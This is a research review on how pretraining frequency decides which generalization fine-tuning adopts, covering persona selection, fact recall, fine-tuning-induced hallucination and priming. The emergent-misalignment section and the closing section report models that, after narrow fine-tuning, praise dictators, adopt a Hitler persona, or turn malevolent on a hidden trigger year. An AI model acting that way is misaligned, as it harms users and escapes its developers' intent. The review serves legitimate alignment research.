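# Pretraining Frequency and the Solutions That Fine-Tuning Adopts

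## What an ambiguous fine-tuning signal leaves undecided

Developers first train a large language model on a large, varied body of text, then fine-tune it on much smaller sets of examples chosen to produce the behaviour they want. These examples rarely determine the model's behaviour completely. A few thousand sample answers are consistent with many general ways of behaving, which agree on the samples but differ elsewhere, and training produces one of these solutions or a mixture of them. A developer can therefore read every fine-tuning example and still not know how the model will respond to a prompt unlike any of them. The outcome may depend on pretraining frequency, which is how often each way of behaving appeared in the text used in the first stage.

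### The stages of training

Pretraining gives a model the beginning of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it better predicts what comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a predictor that can write as many different characters, since predicting a novel or an online argument requires some model of the people in it. Each character, or set of traits, is called a persona, and one of them is the Assistant, the helpful AI that answers users.

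Some models next go through midtraining, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any intermediate phase that uses less data than pretraining and more than fine-tuning, usually with a larger share of code, mathematics and instructions alongside general text. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), developers use the phase to strengthen particular abilities, such as reasoning and handling long documents.

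Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a small set of prompts, each paired with the answer the developer wants. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources this takes by freezing the original weights and training only a pair of thin matrices for each large one, whose product is added to it. For a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, a rank-32 adapter has 327,680 adjustable numbers instead of about 26 million. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of being given them, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely.

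Many of the relevant experiments use LoRA, so it matters whether LoRA gives the same results as full fine-tuning. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one topic and then tested them on others. The rate of such answers on new topics rose with the rate on the trained topic, and this relationship followed nearly the same line across models and settings. For unsafe answers from one of the five, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the slope of that line differed between LoRA and full fine-tuning by at most 0.13 on any topic. LoRA results are therefore a fair guide to full fine-tuning, at least for this kind of spillover.

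### Two solutions to one dataset

A model fine-tuned on three hundred English gardening questions, each paired with a sound answer in French, could learn to answer gardening questions in French and everything else in English, or it could learn to answer everything in French. The first solution is narrow, meaning that the behaviour is confined to the kind of prompt in the training set, and the second is broad, meaning that the behaviour appears everywhere. Both predict every answer in the training set, so telling them apart requires a different kind of prompt, such as a question about income tax. If the set had included a few tax questions with English answers, those would have been disambiguating examples, which are examples that one solution predicts much better than the other. A solution's adoption rate is the share of test answers, or of training runs, that follow it.

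An ambiguous fine-tuning signal is an example of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many different predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They compare this to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and the equation gives no reason to prefer 5 and 5 over 2 and 8. To show that this happens in practice, they took pipelines from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, and varied only choices that ought not to matter, such as the random seed. The trained models scored about the same on ordinary tests but behaved differently on purpose-built stress tests.

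D'Amour and colleagues concluded that a pipeline sensitive only to held-out performance returns an arbitrary one of the predictors that perform well. In language models, though, some of these predictors can be much more likely than others. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to sort sentences into two classes, using deliberately ambiguous training data. In one of their twenty tasks, a grammatical rule (the main verb ends in "-ing") and a superficial rule ("the" comes before "a") gave the same label to every training sentence but opposite labels to the test sentences. A score of 1 meant that the model always followed the grammatical rule, and −1 that it always followed the superficial one. In further runs, they replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set with disambiguating sentences to see how little evidence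 would shift a model off the superficial rule.

RoBERTa models with little pretraining had a strong bias towards the superficial rule. The standard version, pretrained on about 30 billion words, followed the grammatical rule with some regularity and needed few or no disambiguating sentences. The fine-tuning data were the same throughout, so the difference came from the prior, which is how strongly a model favours a solution before fine-tuning. This result is not evidence that frequency in particular made the difference, because a larger corpus contains more of everything and the standard RoBERTa was also the largest model in the comparison.

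### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known case in modern models is emergent misalignment, in which broadly harmful behaviour follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after fine-tuning safety-trained models on 6,000 examples in which the Assistant answers a coding request with a program containing security vulnerabilities. The resulting models wrote insecure code, but they also praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming.

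Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that misaligned answers made up 20% of the samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and fine-tuning on secure code did not produce it.

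The dataset is ambiguous in the same way as the French gardening answers. Both "write vulnerable code when someone asks for code" and "harm the user whenever possible" fit all 6,000 examples. Even on the questions that drew the most misaligned answers, four in five answers were not misaligned, so the model did not fully adopt either solution.

Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the code was still vulnerable, but the user asked for it as material for a security course. Broad misalignment largely disappeared. The code alone therefore cannot account for the effect, and what it implies about its author seems to matter. In Marks and colleagues' interpretation, a person who slips vulnerabilities into a stranger's program is probably malicious or given to sabotage, whereas a person who supplies them on request is following instructions. They connect the experiment with a milder case,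 in which training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states.

The security-course control is less reliable in small models. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and found misaligned answers at rates of 1.8 to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version, which is, if anything, the opposite of the expected result. The first training step did push the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational framing, as expected. The evidence for the control comes from larger models with a more pronounced effect.

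### Keeping the books with odds

Marks and colleagues put their account in Bayesian terms. Pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, and each fine-tuning example raises the weight of the personas that would have produced it and lowers the weight of those that would not. For two competing solutions, Bayes' rule then takes a simple form:

log posterior odds = log likelihood ratio + log prior odds

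The prior odds measure how strongly the model favours one solution over the other before fine-tuning. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the fine-tuning data are under each solution, and multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. When both solutions predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the posterior odds equal the prior odds. On this account, a perfectly ambiguous dataset of any size leaves the model's preference from pretraining unchanged.

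If the model favours the common solution over the rare one by 100 to 1, three hundred ambiguous examples leave those odds unchanged. Disambiguating examples shift them quickly. If each is nine times as probable under the rare solution as under the common one, the first reduces the odds to about 11 to 1, the second reduces them to about 1.2 to 1, and the third reverses them to roughly 7 to 1 in favour of the rare solution. The base-10 logarithm of the odds starts at 2 and drops by 0.95 with each example, so reversing a much larger lead takes only a few more examples. Seven would reverse prior odds of a million to one.

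The same arithmetic shows that "equally well" is a strict condition. If each of 6,000 examples is just 0.1% more probable under the rare solution, the advantages multiply to about 400 to 1, enough to overturn prior odds of 100 to 1 against it. No human reader would notice so small a difference in each example, so an experimenter who wants to attribute the outcome to the prior has to measure how well each solution predicts the data.

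The most direct evidence on how well language models follow the rule comes from examples in the prompt, which leave the weights unchanged. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 sample answers in the manner of a persona it would not normally adopt, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They used the formula above to model the probability that a further answer would be in character, but let evidence accumulate more slowly than the number of examples, so that ten examples count for less than ten times as much as one. On held-out data, predicted and actual probabilities correlated at 0.98. Applying this result to fine-tuning is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

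Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps to reduce prediction error, without computing posterior odds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) shows that running it at a constant step size can approximate a Bayesian posterior if the settings are right. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues trained between ten thousand and a million copies of small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, counted how often each solution turned up, and compared the counts with Bayesian estimates. The two agreed closely, with smaller differences that depended on settings such as batch size and choice of optimiser. But those networks started from random weights, and it is less clear what takes the place of the prior when a pretrained language model starts from one particular set of weights.

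Theory for the pretrained case exists only for very simple networks. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, analysed linear networks in which every input feature has its own pathway. In these networks, gradient descent finds the solution that fits the fine-tuning data exactly with the smallest total penalty, summed over the features the solution uses. Features that carried weight in pretraining can add less to this penalty, so pretraining effectively acts as a prior. How much less they add depends on how large the weights were before pretraining began, and the reduction nearly disappears if they were large enough. Two networks could therefore learn the same thing from the same corpus and still resolve the same ambiguity differently if their initial weights differed in size.

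Something similar happens in full-sized models. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers of a model on unsafe medical advice, the behaviour spread to questions about home repairs along a line with a slope of 0.63. Training only the last three layers, with the same examples and starting model, reduced the slope to 0.37 and so moved the result towards the narrow solution. Other settings seem to matter much less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the schedule of step sizes while training a model on risky financial advice, and found no schedule that gave clearly better behaviour elsewhere for the same success on the training data. The formula is best treated as a first approximation that needs measured corrections.

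### Count, probability and extractability

The prior odds in the formula differ from three quantities with which they are easily confused: raw count, probability and extractability. The raw count is the number of times a behaviour or persona appears in the pretraining text, which one could in principle establish without training a model. The probability that a model assigns to a behaviour depends on the trained model and the prompt. People who write in French on every subject vastly outnumber those who switch to French only for gardening, so the count favours the broad solution in the earlier example. Yet after a question in English the model gives a French answer a low probability, however many French pages the corpus held, because questions in English mostly have answers in English. Later training can also lower a probability without changing the count. Bigelow and colleagues picked some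 of their personas because the pretrained model can write them but post-training has suppressed them.

Extractability is how easily a feature can be read from a model's internal activations. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured it by training a classifier to detect the feature from successively larger blocks of data and adding up the bits needed to encode the correct labels at each step. A feature that the classifier learns quickly needs fewer bits. In their test with sequences of ten numbers, detecting whether the number 1 occurred took 0.29 kilobits, and detecting whether the first number equalled the last took 398 kilobits. Both features held in half of the basic training set, so equally frequent features can differ more than a thousandfold in extractability.

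Even if a model can extract a feature, it may not use it. The RoBERTa models with little pretraining could learn the grammatical rules well when Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on unambiguous data, but they followed the superficial rule when the data fit both kinds of rule.

In ordinary corpora, a pattern's count, probability and extractability probably rise together, since a pattern that appears often tends to become both probable and easy to extract. This makes observational evidence hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues used the model's activations before the harmful fine-tuning to predict between 20 and 50% of the variation in alignment scores across questions. That is good evidence that the starting model matters, but all three quantities could have affected those activations.

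### The question and four answers

When fine-tuning data fit two solutions about equally well, views differ on whether the model tends to adopt the one that appeared more often in pretraining. On the frequency view it does, because the prior odds follow the counts, and the model adopts the more common persona until disambiguating examples outweigh its lead. On a second view, the model adopts whichever solution its existing features can express with the least change to the weights. The measurements of efficiency and stability by Soligo and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, are part of the case for this view. On the resemblance view, the model adopts the solution that most closely matches the fine-tuning examples, so a rare character with exactly the right manner beats a common one whose manner is only roughly right. On the reward view, which concerns reinforcement learning, the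 model adopts whichever of the strategies it tries earns the highest score, and frequency in the corpus matters only insofar as it affects which strategies the model tries.

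## How often a fact appears and how well a model learns, recalls and updates it

The frequency view is plausible largely because of research on factual knowledge. Facts are easier to study than personas because a fact usually connects two named things, such as Dante and Florence, that software can find in a corpus, and a question about it has a right answer. Researchers can therefore count how often a fact appears in the pretraining text and check whether the model learned it. They have found that frequency strongly affects recall. Fine-tuning complicates the frequency view, because the new material that most affects the model's other answers is material the model assigned a low probability before fine-tuning.

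### Counting documents

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, asked whether a model's ability to answer a trivia question depends on how many pretraining documents are relevant to it. They counted a document as relevant if it mentioned both the main entity in the question and the main entity in the answer. For example, any document that mentions Dante and Florence is relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" They found these documents with entity linking software, which matches each mention of a person, place or thing to a database entry, so that different names for the same thing count together. They ran it on 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora and on the questions and answers in two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. If a question named several entities, they used the one that appeared most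 often alongside the answer.

The resulting count is rough. When the researchers read one document counted as relevant for each of 300 TriviaQA questions, 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some of it. But counting either entity alone works less well. Among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the number of documents about just one of them no longer correlated with accuracy. A model may be trained on many documents about Dante and many about Florence without learning that Dante was born in Florence.

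Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. The open model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000, a gain of roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase. Human annotators who could see the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the rarest questions, so those questions are not inherently harder. When the researchers gave GPT-Neo models the paragraph containing the answer, the models' accuracy followed the same pattern as the humans', so the weakness on rare questions comes from what the models retained from pretraining.

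To test whether relevant documents improve accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues pretrained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web text. They then sampled 100 questions from each tenfold range of relevant-document counts, deleted every document relevant to those questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus, and pretrained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, most of which the first model had also answered incorrectly. The second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general, but this is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

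This is good evidence that the documents cause the recall. However, the experiment compares all of the relevant documents with none, so it cannot show what would happen if a developer doubled the count of an already common fact. Testing that would be more informative for two personas that both appear many thousands of times.

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. Across the BLOOM models, accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Extrapolating from this trend, they estimated that matching humans or a strong system trained for the task would take 10¹⁸ parameters, nearly seven orders of magnitude more than the largest BLOOM model has, though the paper's introduction gives a lower figure of 10¹⁵. They expected larger corpora to help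 little, because a fivefold increase in data usually brought small gains and different corpora tend to have few documents on the same facts. For any two of the five corpora, the rank correlation between document counts for the same questions was between 0.87 and 0.97.

Frequency may matter even for questions that a model could work out. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), whom Kandpal and colleagues cite, found that mathematical reasoning ability can correlate with how often terms appear in the training data. A model that had fully learned to multiply should do equally well with common and rare numbers, so such a correlation suggests that the model relies partly on remembered cases. Because this is a correlation, it is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment.

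### The long tail

Long-tail knowledge consists of the many facts that each appear in very few pretraining documents. *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) sorted entities from databases of films, books, academic work and general knowledge by popularity, then divided each list into a head, a torso and a tail with equal total popularity. When popularity was measured by votes on the film database IMDb, the head contained 767 titles and the tail 7.5 million. GPT-4, which could also reply "unsure", correctly answered 40.3% of questions about head entities, 33.4% about torso entities and 19.0% about tail entities. For films alone, the figures were 59.3%, 55.0% and 10.9%. Popularity is only a stand-in for pretraining frequency here, since OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data.

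Training on a cleaner source of facts does not remove the imbalance. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained T5 and LLaMA-2 models on 46 million entries from the database Wikidata, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object, with extra training on the entries that the models predicted worst. The models still memorised entries with common entities and relations better than entries with rare ones. Because the models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, some of that advantage probably came from web text.

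Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, produced much more precise counts by controlling all of pretraining. They labelled the entities in English Wikipedia, including those mentioned only by a description or a pronoun, and pretrained twelve models with up to a billion parameters on it. For any fact, they could look up the training steps at which a model was trained on a passage about both of the entities it links. The number of such passages predicted accuracy better than Wikipedia page views or a count of either entity alone did. Larger models did better on facts found in at least 100 passages, but increasing size from 170 million to a billion parameters made little difference on rarer facts.

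Gottesman and colleagues also tested the largest model every 20,000 steps to see which facts it had gained or lost. It learned and forgot frequent facts more often than rare ones. It forgot 5.2% of the facts in the most frequent group (more than 1,000 passages) and learned 8% of those in the rarest (one to ten passages). The wording of the passages also seems to matter. Among facts with more than ten passages, those the model answered correctly had a somewhat higher share of passages that explicitly named both entities.

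Another of their experiments is closer to a choice between rival solutions. They put a false statement such as "The capital of France is Rome" in the prompt and had the model complete the same sentence. The more often the subject had appeared with the true answer in pretraining, the less often the model repeated the false one, as the frequency view would predict. But the model was also less likely to repeat a false answer that had often appeared with the subject. If familiarity alone made an alternative easier to adopt, the model should have repeated such answers more often. A model trained on many passages about France and Rome may have learned other relations between them, which compete with the new one.

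Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined frequency and model size in one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from topics with fewer than 50 published works to topics with millions, and scored how well each reference matched a real publication. For the 16 models in their main analysis, which had between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted

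quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in a scholarly catalogue, and α, β and γ are constants. The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. Together, the two variables explained 60% of the variance in quality. In a straight-line approximation, a topic with ten times as many works scored about 0.08 higher, and a Llama model with ten times as many parameters about 0.22 higher. S is an imperfect measure of frequency, because a topic with more works also has more distinct facts to learn.

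The S-shape implies that frequency matters most for topics a model has half learned. The slope at quality q is proportional to q(1 − q), so a tenfold increase in frequency has about a fifth as much effect at a quality of 0.95 as at 0.5. Smith and colleagues explain the curve by interference. A model stores more facts than it has independent directions in its activations, so the facts overlap, and the model recalls one only when its signal stands out from the rest. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. Frequency also seems to affect the form in which a model stores facts. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) found that document counts correlate with how well a linear map reproduces a relation from the model's activations.

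Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia's survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several other ways models lose rare facts. A fact's expected effect on the weights is proportional to its share of the training text, so updates from common material can overwrite a rare fact. A model can also lower its prediction error by guessing what is typical, for example that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant. If the same tendency applied to characters, a model unsure who had written a text would tend to assume a common kind of author, which is roughly the frequency view of personas.

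### Storage and recall in current models

The best models of 2026 do much better on rare facts than the trend across the BLOOM models would predict. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) distinguishes between recalling all the verified answers to a question about a long-tail fact and recalling only some of them. Kimi-K3 gave complete answers 52% of the time, and Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 about 50%. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave partial answers in most of the remaining cases and failed completely in only about 2%. Size still matters a great deal, since open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.5% complete recall.

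Kimi-K3 has more than a trillion parameters, far fewer than the 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ in the extrapolation. The tests are different, so this comparison doesn't directly refute the extrapolation. But the extrapolation from BLOOM accounts only for changes in the number of parameters, and developers have since changed the training data and methods too. Some of the improvement comes from letting models reason before they answer, which raised complete recall by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.6-Sol.

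In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why reasoning helps. They tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to where the fact appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two of which ran in reverse, from the answer to the subject. A model counted as knowing a fact only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time.

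Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth, a 5-point gap. Without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of about 21 points. Reasoning helped most with rare facts, narrowing the recall gap to 12.5 points. Storage is a much bigger problem in smaller models. The 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version.

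In the strongest models, then, a fact's frequency matters more for whether the model can recall it from a short question than for whether it is stored in the weights. The storage test may overstate what models store, since a hundred words of context can help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Page views are again a proxy for frequency. But neither problem easily explains a gap that is four times as large for recall as for storage.

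### Fine-tuning on known and unknown facts

How often an entity appears in the data before an update also affects how well the update works. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) continued pretraining several models on documents with updated information and found that an entity's frequency best predicted whether a model acquired or kept the new facts about it. Models learned new facts about frequent entities in the early passes through the documents, then lost them. They learned little about rare entities at any point.

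Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know affects the facts it does know. They first sorted questions by how well the base model, PaLM 2-S, could already answer them. For each question they used ten prompts with different worked examples, and collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. A fact was highly known if the most probable answer was right for every prompt, and maybe known if it was right for only some. It was weakly known if only random samples were ever right, and unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. These categories describe the model's behaviour, and presumably follow pretraining frequency without measuring it.

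They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the known examples much faster. Performance on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had fitted most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. At that point, leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes the model had fitted everything, and the more unknown examples there had been, the worse it did on facts outside the training set. A linear model described the pattern well (R² = 0.86):

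accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the dataset that is known and fitted) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and fitted)

If half the examples are unknown, fitting all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 percentage points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the end of training. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were absent from fine-tuning, though the coefficients were smaller. When the researchers replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model still answered stayed at 61.8% however long they trained it.

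To compare the categories directly, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned on one at a time:

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | Overall accuracy at the best stopping point | Overall accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

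Prolonged training on unknown facts made the model fail on almost half the facts it had previously answered reliably. The model performed best when trained on facts it knew imperfectly, so fine-tuning can improve or damage its use of existing knowledge. All these results come from one model giving short factual answers.

Gekhman and colleagues thought that training on unknown facts probably taught the model to give answers with no basis in its knowledge. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later pointed to a more specific cause in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the smallest of these, accuracy on known facts outside the training set peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

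They then taught the model the countries of invented places. Some had names pieced together from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers. The model learned both kinds completely. Teaching it a million places with realistic names reduced its accuracy on other facts by 39 points, whereas places with random identifiers reduced it by at most 4 points at any scale. This difference is evidence against the explanation that the model picked up a general habit of answering without knowledge, since such a habit should have reduced accuracy similarly for both kinds. In a test with 10,000 places and four degrees of realism, the drop in accuracy grew from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's activations for the invented names became more similar to those for real cities.

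Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links an internal representation of each subject to an answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of a possible answer to an old question by approximately

change = η × (similarity of that answer to the newly taught one) × (overlap between the new subject and the old one)

where η is the learning rate. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece. The model forgets Milan's true country once the accumulated push exceeds the lead that "Italy" had over other answers. Frequent facts may well have larger leads and so survive more of this, although the experiments did not vary pretraining frequency.

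### The vermilion experiment

Fine-tuning can also make new material appear where it does not belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a fanciful text about hurricanes that ends with the statement that joy is most often associated with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming, and they studied it with 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "ramen". They used a separate training run for each text, inserting the text into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of eight examples, then tested the model on unrelated prompts with the same theme.

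They scored priming as follows:

priming score = average, over the test prompts, of (probability of the keyword after training ÷ probability before training)

If training raises the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of the sand typically is" from 0.0001 to 0.01, that prompt contributes 100 to the average priming score, where 1 means no change. The researchers measured eight properties before training, including the length of the text and the model's overall prediction error on it. The best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword at its place in the text. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while those above it caused very little. The relationship held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and appeared after as few as three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart.

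Spillover thus came from keywords that were improbable in their sentences, the reverse of what a simple rule that common things spread further would predict. This does not mean that rare words spread further, because each keyword appeared in 110 different texts and the relationship held among the texts for a single keyword. The word "vermilion", for example, had the same pretraining frequency in all of them, and only its probability in the sentence varied. This also rules out the objection that the score, as a ratio, can grow more when the starting probability is low. For a given keyword, the test prompts and their starting probabilities were the same whichever text the model had trained on.

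To test whether a keyword's low probability causes priming, Sun and colleagues took the four texts for each keyword that had caused the most priming and rewrote them so that intermediate phrases made the keyword more predictable. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, while the models still learned the original text. Two other methods of rewriting the texts reduced priming less. These results support a causal role for low keyword probability, but they don't fully isolate it, because rewriting a text also changes other probabilities.

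The cause of priming remains unclear. The size of the first weight update is not enough to explain it. In standard training, the gradient on the correct word's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the word's current probability. 1 − p is 0.9 for a word with a probability of one in ten and 0.99999 for one with a probability of one in a hundred thousand, so the gradients are nearly the same. The less probable word may still need a larger total change before the model predicts it confidently. This would suggest that priming increases with memorisation of the text, which it did in PaLM 2 but not in Gemma or Llama.

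Priming was also much weaker on prompts with a different theme from the training text, such as questions about jobs after a text about a colour. As in the Bergadena experiment, new material mostly affected related material. If behaviours work the same way, an answer that the Assistant would almost never give should spread further than one it might plausibly give, but mainly to similar situations. This extrapolates from single words, and a persona may have a far wider range of similar situations than a colour does.

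### From facts to behaviour

Recalling a fact differs from adopting a way of acting. A question about Dante's birthplace has one correct answer, and a model that has rarely seen the fact tends to get it wrong. When a fine-tuning signal is ambiguous, the model may be able to produce both solutions. Kandpal and colleagues' curve describes how ability grows with frequency, and it would apply most directly to a persona so rare that the model can barely write it. Two personas that the model writes well are both near the top of the curve, where further repetition adds little ability, but the model could still strongly favour one of them.

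A model can probably store a behaviour without readily showing it, just as it can store a fact without readily recalling it. It may need a long passage to recall a rare fact, and more than a short question to adopt a rare persona. Fine-tuning examples could supply the missing context, as sample answers did when Bigelow and colleagues prompted a model to adopt characters it normally would not. If so, a persona's absence before fine-tuning would be weak evidence that the model had not learned it.

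Gekhman and colleagues' finding about speed gives some indirect support to the frequency view. If a model fits examples faster when they agree with what it already knows, then a well-learned solution should fit ambiguous examples sooner than a poorly learned one. Once the well-learned solution predicts all the examples, little error is left to train the other. But the experiment did not test competing solutions, because its unknown facts had no familiar alternative that fitted the data equally well.

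The studies of facts also suggest counting documents that mention both the subject of a fact and its answer. For example, the number of documents that mention both Dante and Florence is a better guide to whether a model knows his birthplace than the number that mention Dante at all. By analogy, passages that show a type of character responding to the kind of situation used in fine-tuning matter more than mentions of that type of character.

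*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) extends this research from facts to strategies. It hypothesizes that the frequency of entities in the corpus influences which heuristics a model adopts for comparing them, and in what order these appear during training. It tests this by varying entity frequency in synthetic and natural data. This is closer to the question of which solution a model adopts, but a test of the frequency view would have to vary how often the heuristics themselves appear, rather than the entities being compared.

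## The view that common personas are adopted first

The case for the frequency view is less direct for personas than for facts, because personas are harder to search for in text. Software can find every passage that mentions both Dante and Florence more easily than every passage in which someone talks like a Victorian naturalist or sabotages a colleague. The case for personas starts from fine-tuning experiments in which a model adopted a kind of character found in ordinary text, although a rule that probably appears nowhere in that text would have fitted the examples equally well.

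### Old bird names and harmless biographies

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the insecure-code experiment, published *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 with three passes through a set of 208 examples. Every prompt asked for the name of a bird species, and every answer was a nineteenth-century name no longer in use. Afterwards the model behaved as if it were still the nineteenth century, even on subjects unrelated to birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

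Other datasets had similar effects. When the model learned to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia, it answered other questions as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and the 1940s. When it learned to name only Israeli dishes, it began to take Israel's side on political questions. The model's internal features related to Israel in general were more active after this training than before, while features for Israeli food were not.

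The best-known dataset consists of 90 details that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Each detail is harmless and true of many other people, but GPT-4.1 adopted a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on them. In a variant, Betley and colleagues gave these examples distinctive formatting and mixed them with ordinary, well-behaved answers, which made up 97% of the data. The model trained on this mixture behaved like Hitler only when the prompt had the same formatting. The ordinary answers served as disambiguating examples, since a model that used the persona for every prompt would have predicted them badly. GPT-4.1 can therefore learn to limit a persona to an arbitrary condition when the data require it, but nothing in the original 90 examples required this.

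Knowledge from pretraining also filled in behaviour that the training examples left out. The researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that match those of the robot Arnold Schwarzenegger plays in *Terminator 2* and later films. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, the model adopted malevolent goals, although that year never appeared as a trigger in the training set. The first film is set in 1984, and Schwarzenegger plays a killer in it. A robot that is kind in every year would also have fitted the examples, but the model behaved like the one in the films, which is kind only from the second film on.

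Pretraining can make a solution more likely without guaranteeing that fine-tuning adopts it. In one further experiment, each prompt contained a string of digits with a president's number hidden at a fixed position, so that 57201609 stood for the sixteenth president, Abraham Lincoln, and the model learned to answer as that president. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed, but only some went on to answer correctly as presidents who were not in the training set. In those runs, accuracy jumped from chance to perfect during the second pass through the data.

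### Why the change was not confined to birds

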